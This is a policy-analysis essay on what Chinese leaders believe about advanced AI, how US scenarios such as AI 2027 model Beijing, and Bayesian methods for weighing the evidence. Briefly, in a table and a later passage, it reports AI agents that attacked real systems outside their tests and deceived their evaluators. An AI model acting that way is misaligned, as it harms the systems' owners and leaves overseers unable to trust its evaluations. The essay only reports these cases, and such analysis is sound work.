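| AlphaGo finishes its match against Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | State Council's AI plan, 20 July 2017 | 492 | AI would be a strategic industry | General systems |
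| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Politburo meeting, 28 April 2023 | 149 | General-purpose models mattered and carried risks | The pace and the computing power required |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Liang at Xi's symposium, 17 February 2025 | 28 | A Chinese laboratory could compete in software | How much of the US lead remained |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Chen Yixin's essay, 13 September 2026 | 159 | AI can find software flaws on an industrial scale | The hacking came partly from general progress |
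| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July 2026 | Wang Lihong's press conference, 1 September 2026 | 32 to 62 | Agents attacked real systems outside their tests | The agents deceived their evaluators |

The shortest delay followed the Chinese success, and the delays after American successes were five months or longer. We would expect this if good news about China reached leaders fastest, but five cases can't establish a pattern, and the start and end dates of the delays are debatable. For example, four ministries published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, about two months after AlphaGo's victory, but they had probably been drafting it before the match. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1, so he had been invited because of earlier work.

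Several of the dates also follow the official calendar. The Politburo discusses the economy every April, and Wang Lihong was speaking at a press conference for the annual cybersecurity week. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen published an essay in the same magazine in September 2025, and *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* (Liu) describes an earlier one there that already dealt with AI. His 159-day lag may mostly be the wait for the next September issue. The reports of private anxiety in August are evidence that officials knew about Mythos sooner than the table suggests.

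Quick responses can also mislead, because they may show only that somebody was monitoring the news. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry responded within two days to Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI down and keeping chips from China, saying that all parties should work together on AI. That was already Chinese policy, so a spokesperson could have said it without reading the essay. Global Times relayed extinction warnings from Anthropic's researchers just as fast by summarizing an American article. ChinaAET had Claude Fable 5's new score on a test of remote freelance work, 16.1 percent, within about two weeks. Showing understanding would require drawing a conclusion that wasn't in the news, for example that a model good at finding software flaws will probably also be good at AI research.

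It is also easy to mistake repetition for understanding. In November, an expert column on cybersecurity in People's Daily quoted Xi's July question about machines that begin to think. If Xi reads such columns to learn what experts believe, much of what he finds will be his own ideas repeated.

A better measure than speed is whether later official texts correct earlier mistakes. In April the industry ministry's newspaper mistook Mythos for a specialized security product. In September the standards committee attributed the new dangers to general advances in planning and reasoning, and wrote about AI speeding up its own development. By then, someone in the system had understood what the newspaper missed. Chen's essay, published the day before the committee's text, doesn't include this point, so one can't assume that it had reached every minister, let alone Xi.

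The leaders have almost certainly heard of the main events, but they probably know less about the gap, the unreleased models and the trend behind the events. Whether they would change course if they knew more is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Li Yan and Chen Yixin both knew what Mythos could do. Li wanted China to become independent of American technology, and Chen complained about American monopoly and export controls. If they are typical, better information would first make Beijing more afraid of being shut out, and American analysts who hope a good briefing would make China want to slow down may be disappointed.

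## How US analysts have modelled Chinese AI strategy

A model of Chinese AI strategy has to connect what Beijing believes to what it will do, and then to how Washington should respond. The best-known American models differ on the first connection. In some, Beijing is already racing to AGI, in others it will start racing after a shock, and in others it wants something else from AI.

### Asleep or already racing

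In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterward. He didn't think China's leaders expected this yet, but he thought they would once American progress became hard to miss, and would then make an extraordinary effort to compete. He thought they could build power plants and data centers quickly, and steal the algorithms and model weights they lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", as quoted in Transformer. He therefore wanted Washington to tighten security at the laboratories, keep the biggest computing clusters in the United States and prepare for a government AGI project.

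Aschenbrenner at least separated what the Chinese government believed in 2024 from what it might believe later. But evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI can't count against his model, because under the model it only means that the government hasn't yet recognized AGI's importance. An analyst using the model would learn it was wrong only if AGI arrived and China still hadn't reacted.

Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further by making a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the first recommendation of its 2024 annual report. It defined AGI as AI that beats the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would authorize the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating. One commissioner, Jacob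 Helberg, told Reuters that China was already racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's long report contained hardly any evidence of this. The Chinese state's own AGI projects were modest at the time. The commission also didn't consider that a public American race to AGI might persuade Beijing to start one.

### *AI 2027* and its record

In the scenario described in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), China's General Secretary prefers manufacturing to software and has avoided a big AI push. By mid-2026, hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts to nationalize AI research, and over the following year the best researchers merge into one group around "DeepCent", a fictional company. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, so a US government that believed this scenario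 would make laboratory security its first priority.

The dated claims are unusually specific, so it's possible to check some of them.

| Claim about mid-2026 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese laboratory is about six months behind | Right: US government tests found six to eight months |
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power | Plausible, but there is no reliable public count |
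| The state begins to nationalize AI research | Wrong: the leading laboratories are still companies with private investors |
| Over 80 percent of new chips go to one secure zone at a nuclear power plant | No sign of this |
| Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan because of chips | Outsiders can't check |
| Chinese intelligence plans to steal an American model's weights | Outsiders can't check |

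The claims about technology proved more accurate than those about politics. The summary on the *AI 2027* website puts millions of chips and a tenth of the world's AI computing power in the secure zone. In the spring of 2026, Transformer found no concerted move to centralize computing power. That July, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers presented a decades-long plan to link the country's computing resources into one grid, which users would draw on like electricity. This is central planning, but it is meant to spread computing power around. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system does gather chips in one place, but it holds at most 8,192, according to Graylin and colleagues.

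Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that the awakening is still coming, but later than the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded it in February 2026 and found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace through 2025. At that pace, the awakening, which the scenario placed 15 months after its publication, would come after 23 months, in about March 2027. One co-author's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had already put it in early 2027. But in July 2026 Kokotajlo told the podcast 80,000 Hours that things were going roughly as he expected, which weakens this reply.

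A more serious problem is that the scenario has Beijing nationalize the industry almost as soon as it learns about the danger. By September 2026 Chinese officials were writing about AI that speeds up its own development and deceives its testers, but they responded with guidelines and diplomacy rather than nationalization.

In AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, China instead agrees with the United States to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, and 80,000 Hours reports that it gives such a deal a 5 to 20 percent chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, China would sign because its leaders share American worries about speed, disruption and extinction, and because an enforced tie would suit them, since they are losing the race. Inspectors from each country would check the other's data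 centers, and AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

In both scenarios, Beijing thinks AGI is near and knows it is behind, but it steals model weights in one and signs a treaty in the other because Washington offers different terms. In the second scenario, the United States keeps its lead in chips but publishes its research methods, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. Even an analyst who knew exactly what Xi expected from AI would have to work out what he thought he could get from Washington.

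### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from training on American models' outputs, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Washington doesn't act, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing gains an advantage by adopting them faster in its economy and army and by selling them cheaply abroad.

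Anthropic assumes that the Party is "highly motivated" to lead in AI, but says little about whether Xi expects AGI or when. The policies it recommends hardly depend on the answer, because if powerful AI in the Party's hands is dangerous, Washington should deny China chips whether Beijing wants them for superintelligence or for surveillance and hacking. Anthropic's case therefore holds even if it is wrong about what Chinese leaders believe, though a mistake about how Beijing would react could undermine it.

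The political scientist Jeff Ding challenged the model's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic expects armies to field new AI abilities "in weeks, not years", but Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics, not spectacular weapons. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

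The timing matters because export controls give China a reason to build its own advanced chip industry, which would eventually make the controls ineffective. If AI transforms national power by 2028, that industry will come too late to matter, but if the transformation takes ten years or more, the controls may do the US more harm than good. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its chip drive years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

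One of Ding's readers fairly objected that he hardly considers AI that improves itself, which could make the history of electricity a poor guide. Ding's joke that AGI is always two years away also looks worse in a year of such rapid AI progress. His point about organizations holds up better. He describes an OpenAI team that wrote a product entirely with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

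Anthropic also believes that a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. Kokotajlo fears that the approach of an American superintelligence would terrify other countries and might cause a war. The first official Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos were complaints about American hegemony and exclusion, which fits Kokotajlo's fear somewhat better. But later that year Washington got a dialogue on AI with Beijing and a channel for reporting incidents, so Anthropic's view isn't refuted.

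### China as a country that applies AI

Many China specialists think these models start from the wrong goal. *China is running multiple AI races*, a March 2026 Brookings essay, describes Chinese developers as racing toward goals other than AGI because of industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. Transformer quotes the essay's author, Kyle Chan, naming efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party judges a technology by what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals about five years ahead. In this model, Beijing might change its mind if it saw AI affect growth, employment or security, but not because of a higher benchmark score.

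People who think Beijing isn't racing to AGI draw different policy conclusions from that view. It makes selling chips to China look less dangerous. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. Researchers such as Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, see a reason to cooperate, because talk of a race "crowds out" better policy. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that Western governments could study China's rollout as a live experiment, since China may be the first country to face large disruptions to its labor market.

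Budgets and official plans support the description well. But a government can put applications first and still threaten American interests, as it does in Anthropic's second scenario. It can also change its priorities, and the specialists' model doesn't include much about how fast that could happen.

### The Carnegie cycle

Singer and Sheehan offer the most developed account of how Chinese AI policy changes. They describe a cycle in which Beijing tightens or loosens control depending on the state of the economy and how strong it thinks its technology is. A booming economy makes it easier for Beijing to tighten control.

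| Era | Beijing's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, delay of a national AI law |
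| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half | Mixed |

Since early 2025 the two factors, Beijing's view of its technology and the state of the economy, have pulled in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan say this hadn't happened since 2017, but their first era may be an exception, because growth was healthy and regulation was still light. Regulation may have been light because Beijing's view of its technology matters more than the economy, or because officials hadn't yet learned how to regulate AI.

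The model predicts a mixture of control and support for 2025, which is what happened. Officials reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States and told headhunters not to recruit DeepSeek's staff. New rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September. But the government also launched AI Plus in August, and the economy never recovered enough to withstand a second crackdown.

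The events of 2026 are harder to explain with the model. Mythos showed Beijing that it was behind, as ChatGPT had, and the economy was still weak, so both factors favored looser control. Beijing kept promoting AI Plus, but regulators also issued guidelines for agents in May and a framework with a much stricter description of AI risks in September. Singer and Sheehan could answer that the September framework is only guidance.

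But the new texts also concern control over agents that break into computer systems, a danger that grows with the technology whether China feels strong or weak. In the earlier eras Beijing mostly wanted control over information and rich companies, which it could postpone when money was short. A weak economy also used to be a reason to push AI, but the Party now fears job losses from it and, Sheehan adds, the public's anxiety about them, so high unemployment could become a reason to slow adoption. A version of the model for 2027 would need to account for at least these two changes.

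The model's good fit to the past isn't a strong test, because it covers only four eras and they were defined after the fact. It is still useful to US officials as a warning about how Beijing perceives American pressure. In late 2022, American chip controls looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI, and Beijing loosened its rules partly for that reason. The controls turned out to have a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. If the pattern holds, American pressure that makes Beijing feel behind could also lead it to regulate its AI laboratories less.

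### Five recurrent errors

**Treating China as one actor.** In July 2026 a South China Morning Post headline said that Beijing was ramping up computing power in a "tech race with US". Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*, was reporting on the city of Beijing, which hoped to add 50,000 petaflops in six months and become a national "AI highland". A reader who took "Beijing" to mean the Politburo would have mistaken a municipal growth plan for a national strategy. *AI 2027* makes a larger version of this error when it has rival companies start sharing their secrets as soon as the General Secretary wants them to. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, prefers the term "managed pluralism". Treating China as one actor is sometimes a fair approximation, as when the central government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200.

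**Mirror imaging** is the assumption that another government sees the world as one's own does. The secure Chinese zone in *AI 2027*, where scientists live and work beside a giant computer, closely resembles the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos. Graham Webster of Stanford University told the publication Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about one laboratory crossing a frontier into a new era, and that he doesn't find this story in most Chinese discussion. Mirror imaging can also make Beijing seem less concerned about AGI than it is. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and an official who agrees with him may assume that Xi does too.

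Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both describe China "waking up", as if one event would change what Beijing knows, expects and does. An analyst waiting for that event will overlook smaller changes or mistake every speech for the awakening. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* avoids this by imagining several responses to a powerful new Chinese model. In one, the Party takes the model as a warning and, instead of racing, tightens licensing by testing later models for hacking ability before release.

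Both Americans who believe in a race with China and their critics rely on old Chinese statements. Those who believe in a race still cite China's 2017 plan, though it hardly mentions general systems. On the critics' side, Transformer correctly noted in the spring of 2026 that the AI Plus policy doesn't refer to AGI or superintelligence, but that text dates from August 2025. By November 2025, the Party's theory journal was warning of an intelligence explosion.

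The capabilities of Chinese AI companies are an unreliable guide to the government's intent. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive. That was a reasonable statement about companies, but R1 would have been poor evidence of a government plan because it seems to have surprised China's leaders. It is no safer to infer from limited capabilities that the government isn't pursuing AGI, since it may want AGI badly but be short of chips.

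### How governments have judged their rivals

Political scientists found most of these errors in other rivalries long ago. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis showed that statesmen tend to see a rival's behavior as more centralized and better planned than it is. They also tend to attribute a rival's harmful actions to hostile plans rather than to a reaction to their own actions.

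Jervis described two models that lead to opposite policies. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and will take advantage of any sign of weakness. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with more precautions of its own. The same Chinese act can fit both models. Beijing's first chip fund predates the American export controls, which suggests an ambition that didn't depend on them. But the controls have since given Beijing another reason to avoid American chips. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described a small part of a spiral to the publication Transformer. She was at a meeting in Shanghai when Washington published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

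In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments use by examining British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Neither gave costly signals as much attention as scholars of signaling would expect.

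Personal impressions can be right or disastrously wrong. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their summits, while many intelligence analysts were still focused on the number of Soviet missiles. After first meeting Adolf Hitler in 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler would keep his word.

The US government now divides its attention in a similar way. President Trump relies on what Xi told him in person. Government testers measure Chinese models' progress to within a month or two, but their results don't show what Xi wants. China specialists read texts, and may overrate them for the same reason that intelligence agencies overrated missiles. A president who hears all three kinds of evidence will probably trust his own impression, so analysts who disagree need to explain what he would have seen if he were wrong.

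### Who promoted the race story

Transformer's account of how the race story spread accuses US technology companies of promoting it for their own benefit. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and linked every request to competition with China, including its request for looser copyright rules. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funds, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

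The charge extends beyond companies. Soon after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations whose staff and ideas influenced President Biden's chip policy. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. Ding adds that several former Biden officials now work for Anthropic, which may discourage others from criticizing its views on China.

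The story could still be true. Transformer concedes that some of its advocates are sincere, and even an insincere advocate can be right. But an advocate's motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence. Altman's 2017 claim had no such evidence behind it. Anthropic would profit from rules that hold back Chinese competitors, but government tests supported its statement in May that American models were at least several months ahead.

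Business interests also can't fully explain the claim, because companies with opposite interests make it. Anthropic invokes China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia invokes it to argue for selling more chips. The claim may have spread because it can support almost any proposal in Washington. Sacks of New America called it an open secret there that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Frequent repetition is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true, since many repetitions may rest on the same few pieces of evidence.

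### What simulation exercises can add

Some analysts test their models through role-playing games. The best-documented exercise on AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and companies, including Chinese ones, as AI advances over several rounds. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In these games, AI races often led to global instability. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and weak cybersecurity repeatedly changed who was ahead.

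These findings describe the players' behavior. Most people who play Xi in such games are not Chinese officials, and they can only give him motives they already know or can imagine. The organizers also decide beforehand how fast AI improves and how much advantage a lead gives. If the rules give the first team to reach AGI a decisive advantage, a sensible player will race, and the result will seem to confirm that China would too. A few people must also stand in for dozens of ministries, provinces and laboratories, which builds in the error of treating China as a single actor.

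War games are useful for exposing weak plans. In 1964 the Pentagon ran an exercise called Sigma II, in which American bombing failed to make North Vietnam give up and the United States was drawn into a larger war. The players only had to try a plausible response that the planners had neglected; they didn't need to know what leaders in Hanoi thought. An AI exercise could test chip controls in the same way, for example by having the China team respond with cheap open models instead of a giant cluster.

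In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments use written scenarios to prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, just as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. They also want planners to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both examples concern the technology, so a planner interested in China would have to add events that would show a change in Beijing.

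Governments can read the published scenarios that describe them and may be influenced by them, a risk that private exercises don't carry. *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance, and it also reached China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes mainstream coverage there that left out the US-China superintelligence race. If Beijing began to centralize its chips in 2027, analysts would have to ask whether Kokotajlo's team had predicted the decision or helped to suggest it.

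## Combining the evidence and applying it to US choices

The evidence about what China's leaders expect from AI is incomplete, and Chinese officials prepared some of it for foreign audiences. It is therefore safer to compare how well several explanations account for the same evidence.

### Heuer's method and its tests

Richards Heuer of the CIA described the best-known way of doing this in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. He thought analysts tended to pick the answer that looked likeliest, find evidence for it and stop, without noticing that most of this evidence fit other answers too. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, usually shortened to ACH, proposes eight steps:

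1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, including unlikely ones.
2. List the evidence and assumptions that bear on them, including things one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Put both in a matrix and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove items that fit all of them equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them.
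6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not just the winner.
8. Name in advance the events that would change the ranking.

The third step relies on what Heuer called diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Xi's praise for AI as an engine of growth likewise does little to show what he expects from AI, because he might say the same whether he expected AGI by 2028 or just better factories.

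Heuer also warned against rejecting a hypothesis because nobody has found evidence for it. In 1998 US intelligence reported no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and then India tested one. Heuer thought the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations that India was trying to hide. Whether analysts could expect to see signs of a secret Chinese AGI program depends on its size. A decision by a few leaders could stay hidden for years, but giant clusters probably couldn't.

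Heuer called ACH a proven process, but it has done poorly in later experiments. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle with a calculable answer. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and 12 clues, such as his age and language. Half of them had just learned ACH and had to use it.

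In the ACH group, 20 of 25 analysts considered which clues were diagnostic, against 8 of 25 in the other group. But only 3 analysts in the ACH group took the sizes of the tribes into account, against 13 in the other group. The ACH group was also no better at identifying the most likely tribe, with 9 of 25 right, against 8 of 24. The analysts then gave each of the four tribes a probability. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. Rescaling each analyst's figures to total 100 percent and then averaging them across all 50 analysts removed 61 percent of the error, so this simple calculation helped more than the training did.

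A 2016 experiment used a disguised version of the Iraqi weapons case that preceded the 2003 invasion. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) found that the version of ACH then taught to British analysts had no statistically significant effect on two biases: favoring one's first guess and giving evidence extra weight because of when it arrives. The layout of the matrix may also be wrong. Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested 161 staff and students at a British university in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024). Participants who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but those who saw them in columns, as in Heuer's layout, were not.

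Heuer's fifth step ranks hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them, which causes a particular problem with China. Almost no evidence contradicts the hypothesis that Beijing is hiding its ambitions, because concealment can explain both cautious speeches and missing clusters. The hypothesis would therefore rank well simply because it is vague. Analysts can keep Heuer's list of hypotheses, his check on weak evidence and his list of signs to watch for, but they need a better way to combine the evidence.

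### Four hypotheses

Suppose an analyst defines transformative AI as AI that changes the economy or military power on the scale of industrialization, and "soon" as within about five years. The views in dispute then reduce to four:

- Racing: the leaders expect transformative AI soon and act on it.
- Held back or hiding: they expect it soon, but a constraint such as the chip shortage keeps them from acting, or they conceal what they are doing.
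- Informed disagreement: they know what frontier models can do and expect slower or smaller effects.
- Underinformed: they lack accurate facts about the models or the trend, and might change course if they had them.

"The leaders" means the few people who could order a national effort. Any of the four can be true even if company founders and provincial governors believe something else.

The second hypothesis combines two situations that the evidence so far hardly distinguishes, since Heuer suggested merging hypotheses in such cases. Some beliefs fall between the categories. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, although Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Leaders who believed in AGI but not in superintelligence might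 race toward AGI without much fear of losing control.

### A worked example

An analyst can combine the evidence using Bayes' rule. The analyst first gives each hypothesis a prior, its probability before the new evidence. For each hypothesis, the analyst then estimates the likelihood of each item of evidence, the chance of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying a hypothesis's prior by its likelihoods gives a score, and dividing that score by the sum of all the hypotheses' scores gives the new probability.

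Three items can serve as evidence: the *Qiushi* article that warned of a threat to human survival, the lack of very large computing clusters in China, and Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another analyst could reasonably choose others.

| Hypothesis | *Qiushi* article | Small clusters | Chip refusals | Product |
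|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| Held back or hiding | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.080 |
| Informed disagreement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| Underinformed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.048 |

The article is most likely under the second hypothesis, because leaders who expect powerful AI and can't keep up have the most to gain from warning the world about it. It is least likely under the fourth, though still possible, since the journal's editors may know more than the Politburo does. Small clusters are unlikely if the leaders are racing, and only moderately likely if a chip shortage is holding them back, because they could still have pooled the chips they had. The refusals of foreign chips are only some evidence against racing, because a patient government might turn them down to build up its own industry.

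With equal priors of 25 percent, informed disagreement scores 0.25 × 0.096 = 0.024. The four scores add up to 0.0605, so the new probability of informed disagreement is 0.024 / 0.0605, or 40 percent. The table shows the priors and results, in percent, for analysts with other starting points.

| Analyst's starting view | Racing | Held back or hiding | Informed disagreement | Underinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
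| No preference | 25 → 7 | 25 → 33 | 25 → 40 | 25 → 20 |
| China is racing | 50 → 18 | 20 → 33 | 20 → 39 | 10 → 10 |
| China knows and disagrees | 5 → 1 | 15 → 15 | 60 → 72 | 20 → 12 |
| China hasn't noticed | 5 → 1 | 15 → 20 | 20 → 32 | 60 → 47 |

The probability that Beijing is racing falls in every row, and even the analyst who started at 50 percent ends up at 18 percent. But the last two analysts still disagree about whether Beijing is informed. The clusters and refusals are equally likely whether it is or not, so only the article changes those odds, by a factor of two. More data on spending and chips would therefore do little to show whether the leadership has considered AGI and disagrees or hasn't understood it.

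Equal priors aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the analyst divides the hypotheses. If the analyst had listed "held back" and "hiding" separately, equal priors on the five hypotheses would have given a 60 percent chance that the leaders expect transformative AI soon, instead of 50 percent.

The ranking is also fragile. If the low H200 sales mostly reflect Washington's terms and shifting rules, they aren't evidence about Beijing, and the analyst should drop them. With equal priors, "held back or hiding" then leads with 40 percent, and informed disagreement falls to 32 percent. Another weakness is that the best evidence on clusters dates from early 2025 and the article from November 2026, so the two reflect different beliefs if the leaders changed their minds in between. This is less of a worry because observers still found no concerted pooling of chips in the spring of 2026.

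### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods in this way assumes that the items are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. Chinese official texts often aren't, because their writers copy from one another. Eleven days after the *Qiushi* article appeared, the journal's website republished most of it in two pieces. An analyst who entered the original and both reprints as three separate warnings would cube the likelihoods in the first column:

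| Hypothesis | Article counted once | Article counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 7% | 9% |
| Held back or hiding | 33% | 68% |
| Informed disagreement | 40% | 20% |
| Underinformed | 20% | 3% |

The analyst would become fairly confident that Beijing expects transformative AI soon, without having learned anything new. The right likelihood for a reprint is its chance of appearing given that the original already had. This chance is probably about the same under all four hypotheses, so it cancels out.

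The warning from Anthropic's researchers that Cowhig translated went from Axios to Global Times and then to Guangming Online, so a reader who found it in all three places had seen only one report. Few people would mistake such reprints for separate evidence, but a shared source is harder to spot when documents only quote from it. For example, the safety framework of September 2026 opens with a sentence from Xi's July speech, and a later newspaper column quotes the same speech. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, Heuer warns that many related reports may give an analyst no more information than one, and that their agreement creates an illusion of validity. ACH offers little protection because, as the report on the 2024 experiment notes, judging items one at a time discourages people from asking how they are connected.

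The simplest way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to group it by origin before assigning any numbers. Everything that repeats Xi's speech goes into one group, which gets one likelihood. Spending data can also overlap with evidence about chip policy, since a country that turns away foreign chips will tend to have smaller clusters.

Bayesian numbers can look more precise than they are. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to another question with incomplete and disputed evidence, warns that extreme likelihood ratios tend to come from models that are too simple and fail to account for unreliable data. In the example, the article multiplied the odds of "held back or hiding" over "underinformed" by four. Counting it three times multiplied them by 64, which should make any analyst suspicious.

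Political scientists also disagree about using explicit numbers for evidence from a single case. Fairfield and Charman developed the practice, and Zaks criticized it sharply. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) supports the practice but accepts the critics' concerns, and adds a worst-case calculation that shows how far a result depends on the weights. For China, a range is more honest than a single figure. Explicit numbers are useful because two analysts who disagree can find which number causes their disagreement.

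### Four US choices

Washington needs more than a correct estimate of Beijing's beliefs to choose a policy, because each government also reacts to what it expects the other to do. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026) proposes using hypotheses about a government's beliefs as inputs to a tree of moves and expected reactions. Sarma and colleagues similarly want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a trend would change under a different policy. The table applies this idea to four policies.

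| US choice | Racing | Held back or hiding | Informed disagreement | Underinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Slow a determined rival | Preserve the shortage | Gain little, speed up Chinese chipmaking | Buy time, but may raise the alarm |
| State-led AGI project | Adds little provocation | Pushes Beijing to use all it has | May change Beijing's mind | Likeliest to start a race |
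| Sharing risk evidence | May improve safeguards | Gives both sides common facts | Tests Beijing's reasons for doubt | Informs, but may feed ambition |
| Negotiated limits | Need strict inspection | Suit Beijing best, need inspection | Easy to sign and to abandon | Likely to fail once Beijing learns more |

There is a good case for **tighter chip controls** if Beijing is racing or would race with more chips, two hypotheses with a combined probability of 40 percent in the equal-priors example. If Beijing disagrees about AGI, new restrictions mostly help Chinese chipmakers find customers. Keeping the existing controls is easier to defend, because most of the damage to relations has already happened and the controls would matter greatly if Beijing changed its mind. For example, while Beijing discourages purchases of the H200, banning its sale would change little at first, but the ban would already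 be in place if Beijing later wanted the chips.

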